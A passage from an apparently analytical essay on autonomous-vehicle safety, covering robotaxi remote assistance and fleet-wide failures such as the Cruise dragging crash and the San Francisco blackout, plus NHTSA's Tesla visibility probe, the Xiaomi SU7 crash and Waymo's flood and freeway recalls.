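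Other companies use similar arrangements with different limits. Cruise staffed its assistance centre in Arizona with contractors, who could connect to a car's video and sound. Zoox, a robotaxi company owned by Amazon, has staff who assess a scene or suggest a path, and it reduces the number of cars available to riders when those staff are overloaded. Tesla goes beyond remote assistance and allows remote driving, according to its letter to Markey. As a last resort, its staff can take direct control of a car travelling at no more than 2 mph and, if the driving system grants them access, drive it at up to 10 mph. Waymo has a tool that moves a stranded car onto the shoulder of a fast road at 2 mph, but by February 2026 it had used it only in training.

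*Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report from Senator Edward J. Markey's office, lists average one-way transmission delays of 100 to 300 milliseconds and warns that stale information could lead to dangerous advice. The concern is reasonable for remote driving, since a car at 10 mph covers more than a metre in 300 milliseconds. Delay matters much less for a stationary car that checks each suggestion before acting on it. Wrong advice is a bigger problem, because the car's own check does not always catch it. The same report cites an NTSB investigation of a Waymo car that passed a school bus with its stop sign extended after an agent gave the car incorrect information.

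### What the companies disclose

All seven companies that Markey questioned refused to say how often their vehicles request help. Waymo (2026) did report that in February 2026 it had about 70 agents on duty worldwide at any time for a fleet of 3,000 cars, which drove more than four million miles a week.

Those figures set an upper limit on how much help the agents can give. Seventy agents working around the clock provide 11,760 hours a week, or about 11 seconds for each mile driven. If each answer takes 30 seconds, they could give at most about one every three miles, and the real rate must be lower because agents also need time between requests.

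Cruise was more open about its request rate. In November 2023 its chief executive, Kyle Vogt, wrote that staff were assisting its cars 2 to 4 percent of the time. The company said a car opened an assistance session every four to five miles, and that it had roughly one assistant for every 15 to 20 cars. At an average of 12 mph in city traffic, a car would take about 22 minutes to cover 4.5 miles, so getting help 3 percent of the time implies an average session of about 40 seconds. Many sessions were shorter, because cars often opened them before they were certain to need help.

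### A safe stop, then a dangerous one

This arrangement assumes that a car in doubt can safely stop or pull over and wait. On 2 October 2023, a Cruise car in San Francisco stopped, then caused serious harm by pulling over.

At about 9:29 p.m., a woman entered a crosswalk at Fifth and Market Streets against the signal. She crossed the Cruise car's lane and stopped in the next one, where oncoming traffic blocked her way. A human-driven Nissan hit her there and threw her in front of the Cruise car. Cruise commissioned two investigations, one by the law firm Quinn Emanuel and one by the engineering consultancy Exponent. Koopman (2024) combined their timelines in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*.

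| Seconds from the Cruise car's impact | What happened |
|---|---|
| −4.8 | The software's predicted paths for the woman and the Nissan crossed, but it did not consider that the two might collide |
| −2.9 | The Nissan hit her at 21.7 mph |
| −2.0 | The software lost track of her, then detected her only intermittently |
| −0.8 | She entered the car's lane 6.6 metres ahead; braking at once would have avoided her |
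| −0.25 | The software ordered braking and steering |
| 0 | The car hit her at 18.6 mph, and the software classed it as a side impact |
| 0.2 | The left front wheel ran over her |
| 1.78 | The car stopped |
| 1.83 | It set off again to pull over |
| Within 5 | Remote staff connected, with the car already moving |
| 5.8 | Wheel slip, caused by her legs, triggered a gradual stop |
| 8.8 | The car came to rest after dragging her about 6 metres |

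She survived with severe injuries. Without the wheel slip, the car might have dragged her for up to 30 metres.

Exponent found no hardware or software fault. Carrier Management (2024) reported that Exponent identified three errors: the software did not detect where the woman was, misjudged which part of the car had hit her, and got the car's own position wrong. She was too close to the car for the lidar to detect her properly, but the wide-angle camera on the left side showed her feet and lower legs throughout. The software briefly detected the legs but never classified them. In ISO 21448 terms, these were performance insufficiencies, and the triggering condition was a person lying under the car.

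The car had already stopped when it began to pull over, a minimal risk manoeuvre that would usually be sensible after a scrape along the side. SAE International accepts a stop in the lane as a minimal risk condition, so the car left one safe state after a twentieth of a second to try to reach a better one. Koopman concludes that it should at least have waited for a remote agent's approval, because its software had recently tracked a pedestrian close by and the car had just struck something the software presumed might be a person. The staff who connected could see and hear what had happened. According to the Quinn Emanuel report, which Cruise (2024) filed with a state regulator, one of them reported seeing the pedestrian "flung onto hood of AV".

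Waiting would have blocked a lane for seconds, perhaps minutes. Koopman suspects that public anger over earlier Cruise cars stranded in traffic had encouraged the company to move its vehicles out of the way quickly. The lesson he draws has not become standard practice. In its 2026 letter to Markey, Waymo wrote that its cars are designed to pull over after detecting a collision "with or without" an agent's confirmation, but it did not explain how the software makes sure that nobody is under the car.

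Cruise recalled 950 vehicles in November 2023 because, in the company's description quoted by NHTSA, they could try to pull over when they should have stayed still, for example after hitting a pedestrian "positioned low on the ground". Cruise estimated that a similar collision with a risk of serious injury might have happened once every 10 million to 100 million miles, according to Fox Business' *Cruise recalling 950 driverless cars after pedestrian crash*. Its fleet had driven a little over five million miles, so road testing alone would probably not have revealed the problem beforehand.

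By then California had suspended Cruise's driverless permit, partly because the company had not pointed out the dragging when it briefed officials. Cruise staff had played or tried to play a video that showed it, but poor internet connections interfered, and nobody mentioned the dragging aloud. Cruise never resumed its robotaxi service in San Francisco, and General Motors later closed the business.

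### Two cars, one pickup

Remote assistance also depends on the car's software flagging a situation as uncertain. In December 2023, a tow truck in Phoenix was pulling a backward-facing pickup at an angle across two lanes when a Waymo car hit the pickup. The tow truck drove on, and a few minutes later a second Waymo car hit the same pickup. Nobody was hurt, and the damage was minor.

Waymo recalled the software of 444 cars in February 2024. It said the software had wrongly predicted the pickup's path because of a persistent mismatch between the direction the pickup faced and the direction it was being towed. The sensors had detected the pickup, but the software misjudged what it would do next. Uber's software made the same kind of error at Tempe, where it predicted the woman's path from its changing labels for her.

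A car has no reason to request help when its prediction is wrong but looks normal. Even a request would probably have come too late, since Waymo's letter says that remote agents are not there to help with real-time collision avoidance. The fix therefore had to be made in the software.

The second collision is more revealing than the first because it illustrates how two cars running the same software are likely to make the same mistake in the same place. Two human drivers might also both misread the pickup, but for different reasons, and one might notice what the other had missed. Because the cars share software, a single update corrected the whole fleet within weeks, but a situation that confuses one car may also confuse hundreds at once.

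### San Francisco, 20 December 2025

On December 20, 2025, a fire at a PG&E substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and traffic lights went dark across the city. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, as human drivers should, so each vehicle stops and then goes in turn. But in some cases the software sends an agent a request to confirm that it is safe to proceed, and the car waits for the reply.

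Waymo introduced these checks in its early days, when its fleet was small, according to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world*. They made sense then. Suppose one signal in 10,000 is dark on an ordinary day, and the software mistakes one working signal in 1,000 for a dark one, perhaps because of glare or a truck blocking the view. Only about 9 percent of the signals it reports as dark are actually dark, and treating the others as four-way stops could mean running a red light. If a blackout puts out half the signals, about 99.9 percent of those the software reports as dark are dark. Confirmation then adds almost nothing, but the car can skip it only if it has received notice of the blackout.

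The timeline comes mainly from what Waymo (2026) told the California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates robotaxi services.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| From noon | The first signals go dark; Waymo's cars have no notable trouble with them |
| About 3 p.m. | Waymo begins calling cars back because some of its own depots have lost power |
| About 5 p.m. | Confirmation requests rise far above normal, and answers slow down |
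| About 5:55 p.m. | Waymo suspends its service and speeds up the parking and recall of its cars |
| Next day | Service resumes, except where the power is still out |

Five o'clock was also about sunset, but Waymo does not say whether darkness played a part.

The fleet crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. It made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more in the affected area between noon and 11 p.m. That figure counts stops, not cars, although KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) and SFCTA, the county transportation authority, both wrote of more than 1,500 stalled cars. Only 829 Waymo cars drove in the area, so each made about two stops on average. Not every stop involved a dark signal, since some cars were caught in traffic. After more than 96 percent of the stops, the car drove on by itself. In about 60 cases, someone had to retrieve it.

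To clear the streets, Waymo ordered its cars to pull over and park, then brought them back to the depots in waves. By then, many were standing at intersections with their hazard lights flashing, and some blocked others. A driver or an agent can move one stranded car around an obstacle, but a car hemmed in by other waiting cars can't leave until they move.

San Francisco dispatchers called Waymo's hotline for emergency services 31 times, and one of them spent 53 minutes on hold, according to KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures*. SFCTA reported that at least three cars got in the way of emergency crews, delaying an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocking firefighters on their way to two fires, including the one at the substation. In January, Waymo had mentioned only a "small number of instances", according to Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and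 blackout timeline* (2026).

### Who should have seen it coming

Waymo describes the blackout as a "novel challenge" and says its cars handled most dark signals correctly. It told the commission that the event raised no safety or reliability issue that needed new rules.

Koopman agrees that the cars' software was not the main problem. He told Fortune that it was an "operational management failure" because Waymo could not help so many cars at once, and said the company should have suspended service as soon as the cars began having trouble. Smart Cities Dive (2025) reported that he also called the failure "entirely foreseeable". Missy Cummings, who directs a robotics centre at George Mason University and has advised NHTSA, focused on the remote staff. She argued in Insurance Journal's *Waymo's San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* that they exist for the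 moments when the system does not respond as it should, so the federal government should require backup capacity for catastrophic failures. Both want operators to meet extra permit conditions once their fleets pass a certain size. Koopman worries that blocked streets could cost lives in an earthquake.

Waymo's own timeline supports much of this criticism. Signals had been dark for about five hours before the requests piled up, and the company already knew that its depots had lost power. But its cars were coping during those hours, so Koopman's rule would have stopped the service at about 5 p.m. rather than at noon. That would have been at most 55 minutes earlier than Waymo stopped it, but the backlog grew during that time.

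A Level 4 vehicle has to reach safety without a person's help. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, the law professor Bryant Walker Smith considers Level 3 arguably the better label for a vehicle that pauses in a lane of traffic until someone answers, in a way that a human driver would not. The taxonomy's definition of a minimal risk condition is too loose to settle the question, and Smith has long wanted a stricter one. Under UN Regulation No. 157, a Level 3 car gives its driver ten seconds to respond before acting on its own, while a Waymo car at a dark signal had no such limit and kept waiting.

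Waymo's fallback for a lost connection is to find a safe place and pull over. But the connection was apparently working that evening, and the answers were late.

### Eight helpers or 125

A short calculation shows why the answers were late. Let N be the number of cars, T the average time between one car's requests and s the time an agent needs for each answer. The average number of agents busy at any moment is

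N · s / T

If a thousand cars each send one request an hour and each answer takes 30 seconds, the requests keep an average of about 8 agents busy (1,000 × 30 / 3,600). If a blackout makes each car send a request every four minutes, the average rises to 125 (1,000 × 30 / 240).

Requests arrive unevenly, so no operator would plan for exactly eight agents. With twelve on duty, if requests are independent and answering times vary randomly around 30 seconds, standard queueing theory gives an average wait of about 1.4 seconds, and more than four requests in five get an agent at once. Demand also looks very steady, at about 167 requests every ten minutes, give or take 13, and twelve agents can answer 240 in that time. Even after a year of such figures, a manager could see no reason to hire more agents.

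When the signals go dark, twelve agents still give 24 answers a minute, so each of the thousand cars gets one only about every 42 minutes. Each car drives for three and a half minutes, reaches another dark signal and waits 38 minutes for an answer. Once the queue has settled, about 84 cars are driving and more than 900 are standing still. Over 800 cars stop in less than ten minutes, so a company that waits an hour to suspend its service acts long after the jam has formed.

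The real fleet did better than this, because most cars crossed most signals without requesting help and many resolved their own requests. Waymo has not published its request rate during the blackout or the number of agents it had that evening. If all 829 cars had been out at once and each had needed an answer every four minutes, they would have kept 104 agents busy, more than the 70 Waymo had on duty for all its cities two months later.

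The problem gets worse as the fleet grows. Random peaks even out in a large fleet, so the operator needs proportionally fewer spare agents. To give 10,000 cars about the same chance of an immediate answer, it needs roughly 95 agents for an average load of 83. Spare capacity falls from 44 percent of the load to 14 percent, but a blackout would still multiply the load by fifteen. This is a good argument for the size-related permits that Koopman and Cummings want. Even if waits are short on a normal day, a team sized for unrelated problems will fail when one event confuses the whole fleet.

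### Fewer questions, or fewer cars

Keeping 125 agents on duty would leave 117 of them idle on an ordinary day, when only eight are needed. Agents on call could help, but they might need half an hour to start work, and by then most of the cars in the example would be stuck. Reducing the number of questions the cars ask is usually better.

After the blackout, Waymo gave its staff a way to mark a region as having lost power, and cars there no longer need to request confirmation at dark signals, according to Wang (2026), in *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*. One person can in effect answer for every car in the region. An internal alert also warns the company when requests about dark signals suddenly increase. But each car loses a second opinion, so a working signal hidden from its cameras becomes more dangerous inside a marked region. The earlier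 example suggests that this risk is small while half the signals are out. It grows as the power comes back, so somebody has to remove the mark in time.

Zoox's approach of taking cars out of service when its staff are overloaded does not depend on the cause. It works more slowly, though, because a car has to finish its trip or find somewhere to park. Half the fleet in the example would still need about 62 agents.

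The order in which staff answer the cars' requests also matters. Smith suspects that poor systems for sorting requests can make delays compound. If one waiting car blocks four others, staff can free all five by answering it first, because the others cannot move until it does. Waymo told city supervisors in March 2026 that it had created a form of triage and improved its staffing for large incidents, but it would not say by how much. Since July 2026, California has required operators to connect emergency services to a person within 30 seconds. The law addresses delays like the dispatcher's 53-minute wait, but no comparable deadline exists for the cars' own requests.

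Marking a blackout helps only with blackouts. The law professor Matthew Wansley has proposed that regulators require companies to take part in simulated emergencies of different kinds, which could reveal other shared weaknesses before a real event does. Another such weakness appeared in San Francisco on 4 July 2026, when Waymo cars added to the holiday gridlock. *Dead Waymo Robotaxi Batteries Left Cars Stranded In San Francisco Traffic Jam* (Trock, 2026) reports that some of them idled in the jam until their batteries were empty and then blocked traffic for hours. Remote guidance cannot move a car with a flat battery. Two weeks later, ABC7 San Francisco's *San Francisco seeks tougher robotaxi rules after Waymo meltdown fed holiday traffic* (2026) reported that Mayor Daniel Lurie had asked the state for stricter robotaxi standards during major events and emergencies.

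## 2024 to 2026: warnings that come too late in driver-supervised cars

When a robotaxi cannot interpret a scene, it can stop and wait for guidance, but a Level 2 car usually keeps moving and relies on its driver. Safety then depends heavily on how early the driver learns that something is wrong. US investigators have examined this timing in a series of Tesla crashes in glare, fog and dust. Engineers had known about these conditions for decades, and Tesla had built a function to warn of them.

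### How a camera system judges its own view

Degradation detection looks for measurable signs that an image has become worse. The simplest sign is saturation. If the sun drives pixels to their maximum value, any detail in that part of the image is lost. Software can count the saturated pixels and raise an alarm when there are too many.

Fog and dust reduce contrast instead. If an object has contrast C₀ against its background at close range, the contrast that remains at distance d is

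C(d) = C₀ · e^(−kd)

where k describes how dense the fog is. Meteorologists commonly define visibility as the distance at which 5 percent of the contrast is left, which is about 3/k. Software can estimate k from two lane markings at known distances. If a marking 15 metres away has 64 percent of its normal contrast and one 45 metres away has 26 percent, then k = ln(0.64/0.26)/30, or 0.03 per metre, and visibility is about 100 metres.

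Lost tracks are a third clue. The software normally drops a vehicle ahead from its list of objects because the vehicle has turned off the road or passed behind something. If the vehicle was in the middle of the lane when it disappeared from the list, the cameras may no longer be able to see it.

These checks need something in view to measure. On a road without markings, a smooth grey area could be fog, a concrete wall or the back of a truck. If the software never detected a stopped car, a check for lost tracks won't trigger.

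Glare can also be dangerous when most of the image is clear. In a camera with 1,280 by 960 pixels and 25 pixels per degree, a patch of glare 10 degrees across fills only 4 percent of the image, but it covers about a hundred times the area of a pedestrian 60 metres away. A score for the whole image would barely change. A more sensitive check of each area would catch the patch, but it would also react to headlights, wet roads and ordinary sunsets, nearly all of which are harmless.

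Developers can train a network to recognise a poor view, such as fog, from images that people have labelled. But those people can't label a pedestrian they can't see. Another type of sensor could reveal the pedestrian. Later images from the same drive could too, because someone who appears at 20 metres was probably there when the car was 60 metres away.

### From four crashes to nine

When Tesla switched to cameras alone in mid-2021, it developed degradation detection and sent it to new and existing cars in a software update. The US investigation concerns how this function works in Full Self-Driving, a Level 2 system.

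On 28 November 2023, a 2021 Model Y using the system struck and killed a pedestrian in Rimrock, Arizona. Fortune's *Fog, dust and sun glare are causing Tesla crashes* (2024) identified the crash from a federal database. Tesla reported the crash to NHTSA on 27 June 2024, seven months after it happened, and began developing an update to degradation detection the next day. The timing suggests a connection, but NHTSA has not published Tesla's reasons for the update.

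NHTSA opened an investigation in October 2024 and upgraded it to an engineering analysis on 18 March 2026. The table compares the documents that opened each stage, both titled *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2024 and 2026).

| | October 2024 | March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Crashes | 4 | 9 |
| Deaths | 1 | 1 |
| Cars covered | 2,410,002 | 3,203,754 |
| Suspected defect | The system does not react appropriately to reduced visibility | Degradation detection does not notice reduced visibility and warn the driver appropriately |

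In 2024, NHTSA described the suspected defect in terms of how the car responded to poor visibility. By 2026, it was focusing on whether the car detected the problem and warned the driver in time.

In the crashes NHTSA had reviewed, the system did not detect common conditions that impaired the cameras' view, or gave no alert until immediately before impact. Tesla's answers revealed further crashes in similar surroundings. According to the document in which the agency closed the first stage, the system lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it in each of these further crashes.

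Tesla estimated that its update, had it been installed, might have affected three of the nine crashes and would have made no difference to the other six. "Affected" could mean that the alert would have come earlier but still too late. NHTSA has concerns about both the original and updated versions. In March 2026, it did not yet know when Tesla had released the update or which cars had it, and it was about to analyse six more recent incidents.

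The findings are good evidence that the warning function failed in these crashes, but they don't show how often it fails, because drives in which the warning came early and the driver took over produce no crash reports. Nine crashes among 3.2 million cars could also be an undercount, because Tesla told NHTSA that limits in its data and labelling had prevented it from uniformly identifying all relevant crashes. People also crash in glare and fog without driver assistance, so a fair comparison would need the miles driven with and without it in those conditions.

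NHTSA later closed its phantom-braking investigation partly because drivers usually overrode the car. It is harder for drivers to correct a car that fails to react, because they first have to notice the failure without help.

### The intervals a regulator wants measured

On 2 July 2026, NHTSA sent Tesla 24 requests in its *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026). The document defines reduced visibility as conditions that the car cannot clear by itself. Ordinary rain and darkness may not count, because the car has wipers and headlights. A crash counts if the system was on at any time in the 15 seconds before it, even if the system switched itself off just before impact.

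The seventh request divides the warning process into intervals that Tesla has to state for each condition and severity.

| From | To | What a long interval would mean |
|---|---|---|
| The obstruction comes into view | The system recognises it | The car drives on without detecting the problem |
| Recognition | The decision to stay on or switch off | The system has detected the problem but has not settled on a response |
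| First detection | The alert | The driver does not learn what the system has detected |
| The alert | Switching off | The driver has more time to take over |

A long interval is harmful in the first three rows and helpful in the last. If the system switches off one second after the alert and the driver needs three seconds to take over, nobody controls the car for two seconds.

Let t₁ be the time until the system recognises the problem, t₂ the further time until the alert, and T the driver's take-over time. A car travelling at speed v that brakes at a can stop for an obstacle at distance D only if

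t₁ + t₂ + T + v/2a ≤ D/v

Suppose glare hides a stationary car 150 metres ahead of a Tesla travelling at 65 mph (29 m/s). The Tesla would reach the car in 5.2 seconds. Stopping takes about 60 metres at 7 m/s², so the driver would have to start braking within 3.1 seconds. The average take-over time in published experiments is 2.7 seconds, which leaves 0.4 seconds for the system to recognise the glare and alert the driver. A driver holding a phone typically needs another 1.3 seconds, and would hit the car even if the alert came instantly.

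A Level 2 driver can usually see glare or fog without being told, but can't tell by looking through the windscreen whether the cameras still detect the car ahead. The touchscreen may show that the cameras have lost a vehicle, but checking it means looking away from the road when visibility is already poor.

NHTSA also asked why Tesla changed the alert itself. A 2024 update turned the "FSD Degraded" message from red to yellow and removed its chime. Drivers tend to react about 1.4 seconds sooner to a sound or vibration than to a visual signal alone, so without the chime a car at 65 mph could travel another 41 metres before the driver reacts. Tesla may have wanted to spare drivers a frequent and usually unnecessary noise, which could make sense if most alerts were false. NHTSA asked for the studies behind the decision, the counts of correct and false alarms for two versions of the warning software,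 and an account of any hazards missed because of changes meant to reduce false braking.

The letter also addresses what drivers had been led to expect, listing 15 public statements and asking Tesla whether each is accurate. When someone posted that the system struggled in fog, rain and direct sunlight, Elon Musk replied, "Tesla FSD can operate in all conditions". Tesla wrote that the system "can drive in whiteout conditions". A driver who believed these posts would have the same reason to wait before intervening as the trusting drivers who hit the obstacle on the Gothenburg test track.

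In part of its seventh request, NHTSA asked which visibility conditions the system cannot recognise. This is unusually hard to answer because the system raises no alarm in those conditions, so Tesla can't find them in its alarm records. Tesla would have to compare the records with crash reports, human reviews of the video or data from another sensor.

Tesla's answers were due on 12 August. On 6 August, NHTSA extended the deadline to 23 September for eight of them, including those on the alerts and on false braking (*Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01*, 2026). The answer on the intervals was still due in August.

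The public may never see these figures. NHTSA's *Notice of Confidential Response to Follow Up Email of 7/1/2025* (2025) explains that no public version exists of a reply from a year earlier because Tesla claimed confidentiality for all of it. Tesla's *Request for Confidential Treatment* (2025) covers data on 22 reported incidents, and Tesla's *Request for Confidential Treatment* (2026) covers data on eight.

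Bloomberg reported in March that the upgraded investigation could give NHTSA the basis for seeking a recall. The agency appears not to have announced a decision by early December 2026. Tesla has kept changing the software, and version 15 began reaching early-access users in November. Tesla claims that this version needs 25 times fewer critical interventions by drivers, but it did not disclose the baseline for that figure, according to Nedelea, in *Tesla FSD V15 Makes Your Drive Look Like Grand Theft Auto*. Even with a baseline, an average over all driving would reveal little about glare and fog, which make up a small part of it.

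### Cameras alone, or a second kind of sensor

Tesla argues for using only cameras partly on the grounds that different sensors can contradict each other. In August 2025 Musk wrote on X that radar and lidar reduce safety because the software has to decide which sensor to rely on. The false alarms from Tesla's earlier radar showed that this problem is real.

In an April 2025 earnings call, the company also claimed a breakthrough called "direct photon-counting" that, in NHTSA's summary, eliminates the degradation that glare causes. The general idea is to give the network the sensor's raw measurements instead of a picture processed for human eyes. A sensor might distinguish 4,096 levels of brightness, while an ordinary picture has 256, so the simplest conversion merges every 16 raw levels into one. A pedestrian who differs from the bright background by 10 raw levels could vanish from the picture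 but remain in the raw data.

Raw measurements should help up to a point, but once glare has driven both the pedestrian and the background to the maximum value, the data contain no difference between them. Raw measurements can also preserve some faint contrast in fog, but they can't restore light that dense dust has blocked from the lens. NHTSA asked Tesla to provide its test results and to assess, for each crash, whether the technique would have improved detection.

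A second sensor is useful as a check only if the same condition does not impair it.

| Condition | Camera | Lidar | Radar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low sun | Can lose part of the image | Mostly unaffected, because it supplies its own light | Unaffected |
| Fog, smoke or dust | Loses contrast with distance | Also loses range, because its light scatters in a similar way | Little affected |
| Stationary object in the lane | Depends on recognising it | Measures its shape and distance | Receives an echo, which the software may discount |

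Radar gets through fog because its waves, about 4 millimetres long in most cars, are hundreds of times longer than a typical droplet is wide. Lidar is a good check on a camera in low sun, but a poor one in thick fog because its wavelength is only slightly longer than that of visible light.

Disagreement between sensors is itself evidence that one of them may be degraded. If the radar tracks a vehicle 120 metres ahead and the camera detects nothing there, the system can slow gently and alert the driver without deciding which sensor is right. This partly answers Musk's objection, but it doesn't remove false alarms, because a radar echo from a bridge would cause the same disagreement.

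Radar would probably have helped most in the crashes where Tesla's system lost or never detected a vehicle ahead, especially a moving one, because car radars track traffic moving in the same direction well. It is less certain that radar would have saved the pedestrian in Arizona, because people reflect radar weakly and the older radars that Tesla removed had coarse resolution.

Tesla may already have relevant evidence. During the first stage, it gave NHTSA an internal document titled "Radar Saves Us", and in July the agency demanded the test records and internal messages behind it. Electrek's *NHTSA targets Tesla’s ‘Radar Saves Us’ document in FSD crash probe* (2026) interprets the request as a sign that the investigation is turning to the decision to remove radar. The title suggests that radar helped, but the document's contents are not public and could be a few memorable cases or a systematic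 comparison.

Some Tesla engineers reportedly warned that rain and sunlight could blind the cameras, but Musk overruled them. He later conceded in a private message that combining high-resolution radar with cameras would be better than using cameras alone, but maintained that no satisfactory radar existed. 快科技's *NHTSA施压特斯拉交出“雷达拯救我们”文件* (2026), a Chinese news article, reports both accounts secondhand and adds that such radars are now common.

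The crashes alone can't settle the dispute, because nobody knows what a radar would have detected in each of them. Measurements of the sensors could bring it much closer to an answer. NHTSA asked for the maximum distances at which each of Tesla's sensors detects and classifies objects in clear air, fog, smoke and glare, for every version of the system since 2020, which includes cars with radar. If the cameras detect a car at 150 metres in clear air but at 40 metres in glare, a Tesla at 65 mph in glare has 1.4 seconds left, which is too short for any improvement to the alert to be enough.

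### The Xiaomi crash in Anhui

A warning can come late even when the view is good. On the night of 29 March 2025, a Xiaomi SU7 was travelling on an expressway in Anhui, China, with its Level 2 navigation assistance on. Roadworks had closed the carriageway, and barriers diverted traffic to the other side. The car hit a concrete barrier, and all three people in it died. Xiaomi published a log from the car on 1 April.

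| Time | Xiaomi's log |
|---|---|
| 22:27:17 | Assistance switched on, at 116 km/h |
| 22:28:17 | Mild distraction alert |
| 22:36:48 | Warning that the driver's hands were off the wheel |
| 22:44:24 | Alert for an obstacle ahead; the car begins to slow |
| 22:44:25 | The driver takes over, steering left with the brake pedal at 31 percent |
| 22:44:26 | Wheel slightly to the right, brake pedal at 38 percent |
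| 22:44:26 to 22:44:28 | The car hits the barrier; last confirmed speed about 97 km/h |

The driver had roughly two to four seconds between the alert and the impact, and took over in about one. That is much faster than the average in experiments, so a slow reaction does not explain the crash. The car travelled about 60 to 120 metres between the alert and the impact. Stopping from 116 km/h takes 106 metres, made up of 32 metres during a one-second reaction and 74 metres of braking at 7 m/s². She could have stopped in time only if the true interval was near the top of the range and she had braked hard at once.

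An average driver, reacting after 2.7 seconds, would have needed about 162 metres to stop, so the system would have had to alert the driver five seconds before the car reached the barrier. Driving more slowly would also have helped, because the same driver needs only about 96 metres to stop from 80 km/h.

The log also shows that the car had begun to slow by itself, but after the handover the braking depended on the driver, who pressed the pedal less than halfway while steering. In the BMW simulator experiment, drivers given five seconds also reacted quickly but often handled the car badly. A system that kept braking while the driver steered might have reduced the speed further, though braking hard in a swerve is also risky.

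This version of the SU7 had no lidar. Xiaomi said its automatic emergency braking did not respond to obstacles such as cones, water-filled barriers, stones or animals. Detecting camera degradation would probably not have helped, since there was no sign that anything beyond ordinary darkness impaired the cameras' view. The system had to recognise a closed road early enough, and lidar might have detected the barriers from further away. A digital message from the road operator could also help, because the operator knows about a planned closure long before any sensor can detect it.

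On 16 April 2025, China's Ministry of Industry and Information Technology called in carmakers and told them not to exaggerate what their assistance systems could do. It also restricted the testing of unfinished functions on customers and tightened controls on software updates. In September, the country's market regulator announced a recall of 116,887 Xiaomi SU7s because their motorway assistance might not adequately recognise, warn of or handle extreme situations. Xiaomi was to correct this with a software update.

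The same month, the ministry published a draft of a mandatory safety standard for Level 2 systems, planned to take effect in 2027. The draft includes track and road tests and requires cars to monitor whether drivers have their hands on the wheel and their eyes on the road. In a case like the Anhui crash, the tests of how early a system detects a blocked road are likely to matter more than monitoring, because the driver responded to the final alert within about a second. Monitoring could also have mattered, since the car had warned her eight minutes before the crash that her hands were off the wheel.

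## 2026: robotaxis in floods, closed lanes and police traffic stops

In the Anhui crash, the car responded too late to a closed road. A driverless Waymo car in San Antonio, Texas, made a different error on 20 April 2026, when it was travelling empty on a road with a 40 mph (64 km/h) limit and came to a flooded section. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), which Waymo submitted, the car detected water that might be too deep to cross and continued at a lower speed. The water was impassable. The error was in the choice of response, so a better detector would not have helped. Waymo described the same defect, saying that on faster roads its cars "may slow but not stop" after detecting such water.

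### Why slowing down was not enough

Slowing down is the right response to a thin film of water, on which tyres can lose contact with the road at speed. Deep water is dangerous at any speed because it lifts the car. If m is the car's mass, A the area of its underside and ρ the density of water, the car begins to float once the water rises above the underside by about

h = m / (ρ · A)

For a car that weighs 2,200 kg and measures 4.7 by 1.9 metres, h is about 25 cm. A real car is not a watertight box, so it needs somewhat deeper water to float completely. But its tyres lose much of their grip before it floats, and a current can then push it sideways. The US National Weather Service warns that 12 inches (30 cm) of rushing water can carry away most cars.

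Slowing down helps only if the car decides what to do before it reaches the water. Braking at a comfortable 3 m/s², a car needs 53 metres to stop from 40 mph but only 13 metres from 20 mph. A slower car therefore has more time to look for signs of depth, such as a kerb that disappears or a parked car with its wheels under water. If the depth is still unclear, it has to stop or turn around.

Designers have reason not to make a car stop for every patch of water that might be deep, because most water on roads is shallow and another driver may hit a car that stops on a fast road. The defect affected only faster roads, so Waymo may have set a higher threshold for stopping there, although the filing does not explain the cause. In ISO 21448 terms, the flood was the triggering condition, and the weakness was probably in the specification.

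### A restriction on the same day

On the day of the incident, Waymo used weather-related controls and changes to the cars' maps to keep its fleet from driving at times and places with a higher risk of flooding on faster roads. Four days later, its safety board decided to recall 3,791 vehicles, none of which had to go to a workshop.

This remedy was interim. Waymo was still developing a final one when it filed the recall in May, and NHTSA replied that the company would have to describe the final remedy in an amended report. At the end of November, Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, still cited the flood recall as a case where Waymo had responded by limiting where its cars could go.

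The benefit of such a restriction depends on how accurate the forecasts are. Suppose a city has ten days a year with flooded fast roads, and forecasters warn of flooding on 40 days, including nine of those ten. Cars that stay off the roads on all 40 days avoid nine of the ten floods but take needless detours on 31 days. On the tenth flood day, perhaps after a water main bursts, they still have to respond correctly, and the restriction does not improve that response.

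### Three corrections on the freeways

*California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026) reports that Waymo's cars had driven on California highways for years before the company began offering public freeway rides in November 2025. Some of the cars drove into roadworks within months of that launch.

The first half of the table comes from NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026). The second half relies on Rivers, Wilkins's *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (2026), and Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*.

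| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 11 and 19 April | In six incidents in Phoenix, cars drive past ramp closure signs into planned freeway roadworks; Waymo restricts freeway driving until it has made operational changes |
| 18 May | Seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drive between cones into closed lanes |
| 19 May | Waymo restricts freeway driving again |
| 8 June | Waymo decides to recall 3,871 vehicles |
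| 16 to 29 June | Waymo installs new software; freeway driving resumes from 25 June |
| 1 October to 6 November | Eight more incidents occur in closed freeway lanes; Waymo issues an update on 6 November |
| 9 November | Three cars enter freeway lanes closed off with cones |
| 11 November | California bars Waymo's driverless cars from its freeways |
| 17 November | The ban becomes public, and Waymo pauses freeway driving nationwide |
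| 19 November | Waymo files two recalls, each covering 4,488 vehicles |

Waymo made corrections in April, June and November, and new incursions followed each one. The June software, the most extensive of the three, recognised construction zones better, gave them more weight relative to other hazards and slowed the car if it might already be inside one. It also improved the car's response to emergency vehicles in these zones, and Waymo gave its remote agents more ways to help. Agents can guide a car out of a work zone but will rarely act quickly enough to stop it from entering.

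The corrections may still have lowered the error rate, but the counts can't show this without the number of closures the cars passed. The recalled fleet also grew by 18 percent between May and November.

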